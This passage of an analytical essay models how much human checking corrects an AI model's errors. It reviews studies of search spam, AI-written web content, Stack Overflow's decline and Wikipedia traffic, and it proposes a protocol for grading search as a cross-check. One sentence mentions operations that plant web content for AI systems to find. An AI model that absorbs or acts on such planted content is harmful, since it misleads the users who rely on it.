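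That expression doesn't depend on the assistant's accuracy. With k at $1, L at $100 and α at 5, uncorrected error is 0.2% whether the assistant is 95% or 99% accurate, because people catch 96% of the mistakes in the first case and 80% in the second. The only benefit of a more accurate assistant is that people spend less effort checking, until accuracy reaches 99.8% and they stop checking altogether. So the jump may be an artifact, but even without it there is reason to doubt that a more accurate assistant leaves people better informed.

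Huang and colleagues find another way that improving an AI can give disappointing results. Their workers can also do a task themselves. When the AI's success rate rose from 65% to 70% in their example, some workers who did the task quickly but were bad at spotting AI mistakes switched to handing it over unchecked, although they would have succeeded 75% of the time on their own. The improvement therefore left an employer worse off. The equivalent here would be someone who used to read the NHS page and now just asks an assistant.

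Employers can pay people to keep checking an AI's work, but this gets expensive as the AI becomes more accurate. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay rises linearly with the accuracy of the finished work, the payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the AI's error rate. This is because each check becomes less valuable to the user, falling in our example from $1 at 98.75% accuracy to 8 cents at 99.9%. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes related work by Bastani and Cachon, in which a firm may rationally prefer a less reliable AI that keeps its staff attentive. Most people who ask an assistant about headaches have no employer to pay them for checking.

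### Harm to people who didn't ask

The user who stops checking at 98.8% saves 6 cents a question. If nobody else is affected, this is hard to call a loss, even though the user is wrong more often. But people pass answers on to relatives, customers and readers, and an answer can be about somebody else, as in the Munich case.

Suppose each uncorrected error also costs other people money. Users have no reason of their own to keep checking answers once accuracy passes 98.75%, so moving from 98.7% to 98.8% adds 0.94 uncorrected errors per 100 questions while saving the user $6. If each error costs others more than about $6.40, the more accurate assistant does more harm than good overall. If each costs them $50, users who took that into account would keep checking until accuracy reached 99.2%.

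Economists would usually fix this by making people pay for the harm they cause. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers employees who approve AI output and pay a fine if an audit finds a defect. If the fine multiplied by the chance of an audit equals the damage to others, the effort that is best for the employee is also best for society. This works only if somebody can audit the answers and collect the fine, which is plausible when a law firm uses an assistant but not when someone uses one in the kitchen.

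Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that companies that deploy AI also check too little when they bear only part of the loss from errors. In their model, checking effort approaches zero as the company's share of the loss does. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) models a network in which checking is more productive for users whose neighbors also check, so each user who stops gives their neighbors less reason to continue.

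### What counts as relying too much

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. In our terms, people over-rely on a share 1 − c·d of the wrong answers and under-rely on a share c·f of the right ones. Uncorrected error is the first share times how often the assistant is wrong, plus the second share times how often it is right. A warning that makes people suspicious of everything can lower over-reliance but leave R unchanged or even raise it. A review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), describes a study in which all three interventions reduced over-reliance in at least some settings but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

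Under these definitions, whether someone relied on the AI appropriately depends on whether its answer turned out to be right. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) objects that nobody knows this when they decide, and proposes judging the strategy instead. Relying on the AI is then appropriate if it can be expected to do better than the person would. Someone who accepts a wrong answer from the 98.8% assistant has over-relied if we judge by the outcome, but may have done nothing wrong if we judge by the strategy. The strategy seems the better test of whether to blame the user, but we need the outcome to calculate how accurate an assistant must be, because a sensible strategy doesn't protect anyone from the 1.2% of answers that are wrong.

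Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss from following it on the wrong occasions. Suppose two people each reject 5% of the answers from a 95% accurate assistant. One rejects only the wrong answers, replaces them with right ones, and has no errors. The other rejects answers at random. Even if they correct every wrong answer they reject, they also replace some right answers with wrong ones and end up wrong 9.5% of the time. Checking more or less often won't help the second person much, because they need a better way to tell which answers are wrong.

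Guo and colleagues assume that people have their own answer before they see the AI's. This assumption fits a radiologist better than someone who doesn't know whether ibuprofen interferes with aspirin. That person has to get a second opinion from a fallback source, so our model describes that check rather than the user's own judgment.

### Where the averages mislead

An assistant can meet the limit on average and still fail badly on hard questions. Suppose it answers 9,000 easy questions and gets 45 wrong, then answers 1,000 hard ones and gets 200 wrong. Its overall accuracy is 97.55%. If people check 40% of answers and a tester measures a catch rate of 0.8 using easy questions, the formula requires 97.1% accuracy for a 2% limit, so the assistant passes.

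But if checks catch only 30% of the mistakes on hard questions, about 207 errors survive out of 10,000, and the assistant fails. People who ask hard questions end up wrong 17.6% of the time. The catch rate should be an average over the mistakes the assistant makes. Most of those are on hard questions, so the average is only 0.39. Similarly, if people are more likely to check answers that are wrong, the check rate should be the share of wrong answers they check.

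Real differences in difficulty can be larger than this. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) describes a small pilot, with 21 to 36 participants per wave, in which people who were mostly daily ChatGPT users attempted four mathematical problems of increasing complexity. The share who submitted a correct answer fell from 95.2% on the simplest problem to 47.8% on the most complex. Participants could consult ChatGPT, so these scores don't measure ChatGPT alone. Even so, an average of about 73% would not describe any of the four problems well.

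Because questions differ in difficulty, people can also catch more mistakes by choosing which answers to check. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) shows that with a fixed number of checks that take equal effort, it is best to start where a check removes the most error. In our example, 1,000 checks spread at random over the 10,000 answers would catch about 10 mistakes, while 1,000 checks on the hard questions would catch 60. Choosing checks this way requires people to recognize a hard question when they ask one.

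Some errors also do more harm than others, but R counts them all equally. To account for this, we can calculate separately for each kind of question, with its own tolerated error, or add up expected harm instead of errors. Both methods need figures on severity, which are often missing.

A decision may rest on several answers. Dastidar points out that a process with ten steps, each 95% reliable, succeeds only about 60% of the time. If someone needs five answers to plan their medication and accepts a 2% chance that any of them is wrong, each answer can have only a 0.4% chance of an uncorrected error. If people check 40% of answers and catch 80% of the mistakes in those they check, the assistant would need to be 99.4% accurate, compared with 97.1% for a single answer. This assumes that errors are independent. If they tend to occur together, the requirement is less strict. *When Should Users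 Check?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to tasks that an AI carries out in steps, and finds that users should confirm nearly every step if the AI gets 70% or fewer of them right.

The most serious limitation is that the inputs affect one another. Higher accuracy discourages checking, as we saw. It can also make the remaining checks less effective, because *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare errors. Skills may also fade. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models a hospital department in which radiologists must read more than nine in ten cases without decisive help from a machine to stay able to read scans unaided.

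A decline in the fallback sources can also lower the assistant's own accuracy, because it draws on many of the same pages. Suppose an assistant is 97.1% accurate, people check 40% of its answers, and the catch rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4. That fall alone would raise uncorrected error from 2% to 2.5%. If the decline also lowers the assistant's accuracy to 96%, uncorrected error rises to 3.4%. The assistant must then gain 1.6 percentage points of accuracy to get back to 2%, about three times the gain needed if only the catch rate had fallen.

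## Measuring the decline of web search

Search has become a worse check on an AI assistant if it exposes fewer of the assistant's mistakes (a lower catch rate, d) or leads people to reject more correct answers (a higher false-alarm rate, f). The main studies of search and the web measure neither rate. They count spam, AI-written pages, or popular and credible websites, and any of these counts can change without search results becoming less accurate.

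AI-written pages make the web less accurate only if they are wrong more often than pages written by people, so their share alone, which gets the most attention, doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose people's pages are wrong 10% of the time. If AI-written pages are wrong 15% of the time and grow from none to a quarter of the web, the overall error rate rises from 10% to 11.25%. If they are wrong 5% of the time, it falls to 8.75%. People made plenty of mistakes without AI. For example, the HealthTap answers that left out the aspirin warning all predate ChatGPT by years.

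### Spam in search results

Search engine optimization (SEO) means designing pages so that search engines rank them higher. Much of it is harmless and makes good pages easier to find. It becomes a problem when a site earns more from ranking well than from being accurate. For example, many product reviews contain affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader clicks through to a shop and buys something, whether or not anybody tested the product.

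Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, tracked 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" for about a year, until September 2023. Roughly every two weeks, they saved the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. They also ran the searches on ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks pages mainly by matching words. Pages with affiliate links made up 29% of the results from Google, 42% from Bing and 41% from DuckDuckGo, compared with 18% from ChatNoir. On average, pages nearer the top had more affiliate links and more repetitive text.

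Bevendorff and colleagues concluded that search engines and spammers were in a constant struggle, with Google's results somewhat better at the end of the year than at the start. Google's updates to its ranking system removed many spam sites, but pages with affiliate links slowly regained ground between updates. Bing's results started out worse and improved more. Among its pages with the most affiliate links, the number of links fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023. But the vocabulary of the results became steadily more repetitive on all the search engines.

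In *It's the worst quality results on Google I've seen* (Confino, 2024), Google said that the study "looked narrowly at product review content" and didn't reflect the billions of other searches people make. This objection is fair, because product reviews attract spam by leading directly to sales, and a page about spacing aspirin and ibuprofen has much less to sell. The study also didn't check whether the reviews were wrong, and a repetitive page full of affiliate links can still recommend good headphones. But the study shows that the quality of results can change within weeks, so two measurements a year apart could show a decline or an improvement depending on when Google last updated its rankings.

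Lily Ray, an SEO executive, told Confino that spammers moved their links onto Reddit, LinkedIn and other sites after Google began ranking posts by ordinary users higher in 2023. *GEOHunter* (2026) describes operations that place content for AI systems to find. This kind of spam can work without anyone visiting the page, whereas older spam had to persuade a human reader.

### How much of the web is AI-written

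Estimates of the AI-written share of the web range from 10% to 35%, partly because they count different things. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled pages in all languages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled English pages from the same archive. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly published English-language websites from the Internet Archive. These three studies also counted text that AI edited or helped to write. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counted whole sites on which most of the prose is AI-written.

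| Study | What it counts | Date | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
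| He and Govindan | Sites with mostly AI-written prose | January to July 2026 | 20.9% |

The age of the pages counted explains one large gap. Old pages written by people stay online for years, so AI's share of all pages is much lower than its share of new ones. In a single snapshot of the web, Bestvater and colleagues put AI's share at 10% of all pages and 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The 35% figure is less certain, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date and those pages may not be typical.

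Visokay and colleagues put the AI-written share of English pages at 32.8%, while Bestvater and colleagues put it at 10%. Age doesn't explain the difference. The two teams sampled the same archive a month apart, and both used Open Pangram, a program that looks for patterns typical of AI writing. Only Visokay and colleagues corrected for the program's errors.

A detector misses some AI-written pages and wrongly flags some human ones. If we know how often it does each, we can estimate the true share:

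AI-written share = (share flagged − false-positive rate)/(detection rate − false-positive rate)

The detector flagged about 1% of the pages in the Pew sample from before ChatGPT, nearly all of them presumably false positives. In one benchmark test by Visokay and colleagues, it caught 72% of fully AI-generated English texts. Correcting for these rates raises Pew's 10% to 9/71, or about 13%, which closes only a small part of the gap.

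The teams also set the detector differently. Visokay and colleagues' version flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022, so it was more likely to label a page AI-written and probably caught more pages with lightly edited text. They also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, and AI writing is less common on short pages. We can't tell whether these differences explain the rest of the gap, so the share of English pages that are AI-written remains uncertain.

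Visokay and colleagues give a narrow range of 22.9% to 24.4% for all pages, but that range depends on their assumptions. Nobody has a large set of recent web pages whose authorship is known, so they had to assume that the detector catches AI text on the web about as often as it does in benchmarks. They used a second detector, Binoculars, on English pages, but their model implies that it was barely better than chance there. He and Govindan also use Binoculars, but make it more reliable by combining its scores for 15 pages from each site. In testing, this method wrongly flagged only 0.12% of human-written sites. Because Binoculars misses text from the newest models, they call their figures lower bounds.

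Estimates for other languages are even less reliable. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 17% of pages with no English are AI-written, but their detector caught only 36% of AI-written texts in a non-English benchmark. More than half of the non-English pages were in languages for which the researchers had no test texts. Uncorrected counts can also be far too high. The detector flagged 28.5% of pre-2022 pages that mix English with another language, although almost none of them could have been AI-written.

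The studies agree better on where AI text appears. Visokay and colleagues grouped websites by how many other sites link to them, counting links from well-linked sites more heavily. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages on the best-linked sites, such as those of the Internet Archive and the European Union, and on 27.5% of pages on the least-linked sites, which include those of many small businesses. The share was 29.5% on .com sites and 5.8% on .gov sites. Pew Research Center reports lower figures but also finds far less AI text on government sites. Someone who checks an answer on the FDA's website is therefore much less likely to encounter AI text than someone who opens an obscure commercial page.

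### Whether the web has become less accurate

Dolezal and colleagues sampled websites from 33 months between August 2022 and May 2025. They used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to pick out up to five checkable claims from each page. Fifty people recruited online then looked for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence, or having conflicting evidence. The researchers compared each month's share of refuted claims with how much AI text their detector found that month.

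A fact-check of claims on the web found no significant link between the amount of AI text in a month and the share of claims refuted. Months with more AI text had slightly fewer refuted claims (a correlation of −0.19), but a correlation at least that far from zero would arise by chance about 27% of the time if there were no link (p = 0.27). In a survey of American adults by the same researchers, about 75% leaned toward agreeing that they were encountering false information more often as AI content spread. The fact-check is better evidence than the survey, because people's impressions of the web may reflect what they have heard about AI, so anyone who claims that AI text has made the web less accurate needs to explain the fact-check's result.

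The test could still have missed a moderate decline, so its result is strong evidence only against a very large one. If each of the 50 fact-checkers judged five pages with five claims each, they gave at most 1,250 verdicts, or about 38 a month. Suppose 10% of human-written claims and 15% of AI-written ones are false. As AI text grew from nothing to 35% of new sites, the share of false claims would have risen by less than 2 percentage points. With 38 claims a month, chance alone typically moves the monthly figure by about 5 points. By our rough calculation, the test would have had a good chance of detecting a difference only if AI-written claims were false more than three times as often as human-written ones.

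The choice of claims also affects the error count. The researchers counted only refuted claims as errors, so they didn't count invented details that nobody could confirm or disprove. They also asked the model to leave out vague statements, and checking a list of claims can't detect what a page omitted. A page saying that ibuprofen relieves headaches would pass even if it didn't warn people who take aspirin. The fact-checkers spent an average of 41 minutes on their batch, or less than two minutes per claim if every page had five claims.

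The sample consists of one page from each of a set of new English-language websites, whether or not anybody read them. A search engine might hide most of the bad ones or favor them. The sample ends in May 2025, and newer AI models may make fewer mistakes or different ones.

Dolezal and colleagues found that pages became more alike. They converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how close pairs of texts were. Average similarity rose in months with more AI text (a correlation of 0.47, p = 0.004), and it was 33% higher among AI-written pages than among the others (0.070 versus 0.053, on a scale where 1 is the maximum). Both scores were low, so most pairs of pages still had little in common. If the greater similarity extends to answers to the same question, opening a second page is less likely to expose a mistake in the first, though similarity alone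 doesn't make pages wrong.

### What people see when they search

When people check something online, the few pages they open matter more than the web as a whole. Between February and August 2025, He and Govindan searched Bing for 10,000 wikiHow titles, which people might type when looking for instructions. Of the 18,169 sites in the results with enough text to classify, 13.6% were mostly AI-written. About two-thirds of the searches had at least one such site in the top 20 results, though this doesn't measure how often one was near the top.

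It is unclear whether search makes people more or less likely to encounter AI-written text. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) found that 9.84% of sites in Bing's results were mostly AI-written, compared with 4.30% of a random sample of the web. But the random sample included sites archived as early as 2020. Among sampled sites first archived in 2024 or 2025, the share was 10.08%, about the same as in Bing's results. The researchers also found no significant evidence that Bing ranked AI-written sites lower.

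Many people now see an AI answer before any search results. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares three sets of sources for 11,500 queries run in December 2025: Google's ordinary first page, the sources in its AI Overviews, and those cited by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google chatbot model. AI Overviews appeared for 51.5% of a representative set of real searches. They were most common for long questions that asked for information, which people are also likely to ask an assistant.

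| | Google results | AI Overviews | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| First source is from one of the 1,000 most popular websites | 52.7% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| Overlap between the sources in two runs of the same query | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.46 |

The pages in an AI Overview and the ordinary results for the same query had an average overlap of only 0.18, measured as the number of pages in both lists divided by the number in either. Someone who reads the overview and then scrolls down will mostly find different pages. That is encouraging for cross-checking, but different pages can repeat the same mistake. Low overlap isn't unique to AI, since Google's ordinary results overlapped even less with Bing's.

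Grossman and colleagues compared sources but did not grade answers. One mistake they describe shows why the popularity and credibility of sources are imperfect substitutes for grading. Before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, they searched for who had won, and the AI Overview named Paul. It cited several sources, but the claim appeared in only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account. The other sources didn't prevent the error, though they might have helped a reader notice it.

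Studies disagree about whether AI Overviews draw on less credible sources than ordinary search results. For questions about politicians, Grossman and colleagues found that 10.6% of the rated sources in ordinary results had questionable credibility, compared with 11.4% in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini's answers. Only about half of the sources had ratings. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found that the overviews' sources were more credible than the first-page results beside them. They also found that the cited pages didn't support 11.0% of the overviews' claims, and that this lack of support was mostly unrelated to the pages' credibility. Counting credible websites therefore can't replace checking what people would learn from them.

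### A protocol for grading search

To estimate d and f, researchers need questions with known answers, an assistant's answers to them, and the search results someone would use to check the assistant's answers. The following steps would work for a single field, such as drug interactions.

1. Draw a random sample of real questions from search logs. Grossman and colleagues took 5,000 queries from ORCAS, a public collection of real searches. Researchers should include recent topics as well as old ones, because search may get worse at one and not the other.
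2. Have two specialists write the correct answers from primary documents before anyone looks at the search results. Set aside questions on which the specialists disagree.
3. Ask the assistant every question, and mark its answers as right or wrong.
4. Run each search at least twice from the same type of device and location, and save the pages on the first screen of results. Record any AI Overview separately, since it is another assistant's answer.
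5. Have graders record the answer each page gives, if any, without telling them the assistant's answer or when the search took place.
6. Repeat the searches every few months, and update the correct answers when the evidence changes.

In this test, d is the share of the assistant's wrong answers for which search gives the right answer, and f is the share of its right answers for which search gives a wrong one. When pages disagree, researchers need a rule for which answer to count. They could use the first page that answers the question, then repeat the analysis with the majority of the first three, and report both results. Each result measures what a person could learn by following that rule, though real people may do better or worse.

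Researchers should check the same saved answers in every round to separate changes in search from changes in the assistant. They should also check the assistant's current answers, because a newer version may make mistakes that are harder to detect. Nobody can run today's questions on the Google of 2019, so the first round must be the baseline.

The number of mistakes limits how precisely researchers can measure the catch rate, d. An assistant that is wrong on 5% of 1,000 questions makes only 50 mistakes, so a catch rate of 0.7 would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 0.7 to 0.6 between two separate samples, researchers would need about 350 mistakes in each sample, or 7,000 questions per sample. They should need fewer mistakes if they check the same saved ones both times. They could also pool mistakes from several assistants,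 but d would then no longer describe any one assistant.

Suppose researchers save 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones, check them against search, and repeat the check a year later. We assume people check 40% of answers and believe what search gives them.

| | First round | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that search corrects | 35 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Catch rate, d | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Right answers that search contradicts with a wrong one | 19 of 950 | 38 of 950 |
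| False-alarm rate, f | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Uncorrected error, R | 4.4% | 5.3% |

If nobody checked, people would be wrong on 5% of their questions. Checking helped in the first round, but a year later it did more harm than good. About four-fifths of the increase in uncorrected error comes from false alarms, because the assistant gives 19 right answers for every wrong one. The fall in corrected mistakes from 35 to 30 could easily be chance, but the rise in false alarms from 19 to 38 probably isn't.

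## Measuring the decline of forums, reference sites and news sites

A source's use, coverage and accuracy can decline separately, but most reports of decline rely on page views or question counts, which measure only use. The protocol for grading search can also measure a forum's coverage and accuracy if testers separate old topics from new ones.

As a made-up example, suppose testers search a programming forum for 100 questions about older software and 100 about software from the past year.

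| | Two years ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly visits | 10 million | 5 million |
| Questions about older software with an answer | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Questions about new software with an answer | 70 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Share of those answers that are correct | 80% | 80% |

The forum's answers are as accurate as ever, but it no longer covers most new software. If an assistant makes mistakes equally often on questions about new and older software, and a correct forum answer always exposes the mistake, the catch rate falls from 0.64 to 0.42. The lost visits also lower the check rate if those visitors came to check something, but not if they came for answers that they now get from an assistant.

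### Counting questions on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, has one of the best-documented declines of any forum. Its users asked over 200,000 questions a month in early 2014 and 3,862 in December 2025, according to Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall*. Reports for 2026 conflict, although most use the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for querying the site's database.

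Some of the confusion about Stack Overflow's question counts comes from partial months. On January 5, Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* (2026) put the monthly total at about 300. That figure probably covers only the first few days of January, because PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives 2,910 for the whole month, or about 280 every three days. Poleg avoids this mistake in *Questions Humans Still Ask* by counting only complete months.

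The totals for complete months also change. PPC Land reported the August counts below, and *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported the October ones.

| Month of the questions | Counted in August 2026 | Counted in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,204 | 207,169 |
| December 2024 | 17,938 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 3,314 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,076 | 1,705 |
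| July 2026 | 1,442 | 1,175 |

The usual query leaves out deleted questions, and many questions from recent months are soon deleted. July's total had dropped to 1,304 by mid-August, according to Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026). By October it was 18% below the first count, while the total for March 2014 had barely changed. A recent month's total is therefore higher than it will be a year later. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) gives 25,566 questions for December 2024, apparently from an earlier count, and so calculates a fall of 76.5% since ChatGPT's release, compared with 84% using the October figures.

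Older questions have also had more time to be deleted, so the true decline since 2014 is probably steeper than any of these counts suggest. *Stack Overflow’s forum is dead thanks to AI* (jpluimers, 2026) provides a query that avoids this problem by using a different table in the same database, one that keeps deleted questions.

The totals for December 2025 and June 2026 are higher in the October figures than in the August figures, which deletion can't explain. Moderators may have restored some questions, or one of the reports may contain errors. The August figures show a 34% rise in questions from June to July, which PPC Land noted as a possible sign of stabilization, but the October figures show a 31% fall. We can learn very little from monthly changes of this size, but the long decline is beyond doubt. Cornelißen counts 969 questions for September 2026, less than half a percent of the peak.

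### Why people stopped asking

The decline began well before ChatGPT. PPC Land's annual totals peak at 2.18 million questions in 2016 and fall to 1.34 million in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. They then drop to 109,000 in 2025.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* (2025) traces the start of Stack Overflow's decline to 2014, when moderators began closing more questions, and closing them faster. The newsletter's author stopped asking questions around then because the site felt unwelcoming. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of whom had their question closed, got no response or received unexplained negative scores. The number of questions jumped when the pandemic sent programmers home in March 2020, then declined faster from June. Around the same time, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*, developers began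 joining programming groups on Discord and Telegram, where asking questions was more relaxed. jpluimers adds that people had already asked many of the basic questions and few new programming languages had become popular.

Observers offered these explanations without estimating how large each effect was. Stricter moderation probably didn't drive people away quickly, since the number of questions asked each year stayed above two million through 2017. It could still have discouraged newcomers who would have become regulars, but that loss would take years to show up in the totals.

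*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates ChatGPT's own effect by comparing Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were programming sites, the Russian-language Stack Overflow and China's Segmentfault. ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China, though people could reach it through VPNs. The other two were Mathematics and Math Overflow, chosen because the free version of ChatGPT was bad at mathematics at the time, scoring in the bottom fifth on an advanced high-school exam.

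Before ChatGPT's release, posting on Stack Overflow moved roughly in parallel with posting on these comparison sites. Six months after the release, it was 25% lower relative to them. The average reduction over those six months was 15%, because people took up ChatGPT gradually. The researchers treat 25% as a lower bound because ChatGPT may also have drawn some people away from the comparison sites, which would make its real effect larger.

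That estimate covers only the period to May 2023. Stack Overflow's moderators went on strike that summer in a dispute over AI-generated posts. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the strike as a conflict between a community and the company that runs its platform. Poleg warns that the strike and later changes in AI policy also disrupted the question counts, so the fall since 2022 should not be attributed entirely to AI. AI is still the most plausible main cause, because the monthly total took more than eight years to halve before ChatGPT and then fell by 84% in about two years.

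### Whether the answers got worse

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also looked at quality, using the votes that readers give to posts. They found no significant change after ChatGPT's release. Posting fell by similar amounts among beginners and experts, so the site was losing good posts along with bad ones.

Votes measure accuracy imperfectly because readers can upvote code that is wrong or unsafe. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) cites earlier studies in which most code examples in answers would not compile and a substantial number were insecure. Readers had relied on those answers for years. A stable average vote could mean that answers were about as flawed as before, but it can't show how flawed they were.

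In later research, Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland tracked 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). This seems to conflict with del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' finding that declines in the first six months were similar across levels of expertise. However, Ching measured expertise by reputation, while they used the number of earlier posts.

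Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, grouped active users by their main activity in the year before ChatGPT. In the following year, people who had mainly answered questions wrote fewer answers. People who had mainly asked questions wrote more answers, and these became more similar to ones the researchers generated with GPT-3.5. Askers accepted a smaller share of this second group's answers than before but a larger share of the first group's, so the overall effect on accuracy could go either way. Even if the second group's answers are correct, their growing similarity to AI answers is a concern because people may be checking an assistant against its own output.

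### Harder questions, but fewer of them

The questions people still ask have become harder. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI model to rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. The share of questions about rare topics also grew. Han and colleagues conclude that AI erodes easy knowledge first and that complex knowledge persists.

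The number of advanced questions can fall sharply even as their share of all questions rises. If the shares for Python held across the whole site, Cornelißen's totals imply that people asked about 16,400 advanced questions in November 2022 and 2,200 in December 2025. That would be a fall of 86%, compared with 99% for basic questions.

Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, describes research by Neha Sharma and Simin Li that calls for the same caution. They classed a question as novel if its tags, the subject labels that users attach, had never appeared together before. Seven months after ChatGPT's release, novel questions made up 40.9% of posts, the highest share between 2020 and 2023. The number of novel questions also rose at first, by about 1,672 a month, while questions on existing topics fell by about 10,669. But the whole site received only 969 questions in September 2026,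 fewer than that early increase in novel ones.

Tags are also a rough guide to novelty. A question that combines two old tools in an unusual way counts as new, but one about how last week's version of a popular library changed a familiar command may not, because it has the same tags as older questions. The second kind of question is probably more important for checking an assistant.

### Old answers and new software

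About 24 million old questions remain on Stack Overflow, and many of their answers, such as how to sort a list in Python, will stay useful for years. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), a senior vice president at the company makes a similar argument, saying that the site's knowledge hasn't disappeared and that people are reaching it in new ways.

Besides missing new software, an archive of old answers can cause false alarms. Suppose an assistant correctly gives the new form of a command that changed last month. A programmer who checks it on Stack Overflow finds a popular answer from 2016 with the old form, and may replace correct code with it. As software changes, an unedited archive can expose fewer mistakes and lead people to reject more correct answers. Cornelißen notes that dates and comments on old threads used to help, because someone would usually add that a solution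 had stopped working in version 3. With fewer people on the forums, such warnings will probably become rarer.

Some discussion has moved from Stack Overflow to other sites. jpluimers thinks that a lot of it moved to GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, and that some went to Discord and Telegram. Han and colleagues point out that Reddit had no comparable decline. Counting only Stack Overflow questions therefore overstates the decline in how much programmers help each other.

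The new discussions are more useful for cross-checking if strangers can find them. Many GitHub discussions are public and appear in search results. A Discord group may give its members excellent answers, but someone who searches the web for an error message generally won't find them. An assistant's answer is usually even harder to reuse. As Kim and colleagues note, it isn't scrutinized by a community or kept in a searchable archive, so the next person with the same problem can't compare their own answer with it.

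Reading and asking can also change at different rates. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% of respondents visited less for simple questions, while 16% visited more to check the sources of AI answers. The company recruits respondents partly through its own site, so the survey probably underrepresents people who have left the site entirely. Outsiders' traffic estimates have problems too. Stack Overflow complained in 2023 that widely shared graphs of its traffic were misleading because it had changed how it measured visits.

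### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Bot traffic nearly obscured a decline in Wikipedia's human readership. Around May 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the site, noticed unusually heavy traffic that seemed to come from people, mostly in Brazil. It improved its bot detection and reanalyzed the traffic from March to August. Much of the surge had come from bots designed to look human. Excluding them, human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. PPC Land reports that total visits still rose over the year because crawler traffic grew by more than human traffic fell.

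The decline differs widely between subjects. Loess (2026) reports in *Wikipedia pageviews in R* that Wikipedia's statistics articles lost more than half their readers in four years. Readers can ask an assistant to explain a p-value instead, and Kim and colleagues cite research in which both views and edits fell more for articles that overlapped with ChatGPT's answers. But the four-year comparison is reliable only if Wikimedia separated bots from people equally well throughout.

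AI Overviews explain at most part of the loss. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) describes a University of Washington paper that found AI Overviews reduced visits from search engines to Wikipedia by about 5%. Google disputes the researchers' measure. The estimate excludes people who go straight to a chatbot instead of searching.

The Foundation worries that fewer visitors will mean fewer volunteer editors and donors. That is plausible, since most editors presumably started as readers, but it is a prediction about future articles. A fall in page views is not evidence that existing articles have got worse. A shortage of editors would probably show first in articles that need frequent updates, such as those on new drugs, and in how long vandalism stays up.

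Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, ran AI detectors on English articles created in August 2024. The detectors flagged about 5% of them, using a threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of articles from before ChatGPT. The flagged articles tended to be lower quality and were often self-promotional. But new articles are a tiny part of the encyclopedia, and editors delete many bad ones. To find out whether Wikipedia as a whole has become less accurate, researchers would have to repeat something like Nature's 2005 comparison on a fixed set of articles, this time counting correct statements as well as errors.

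### Searches that end without a click

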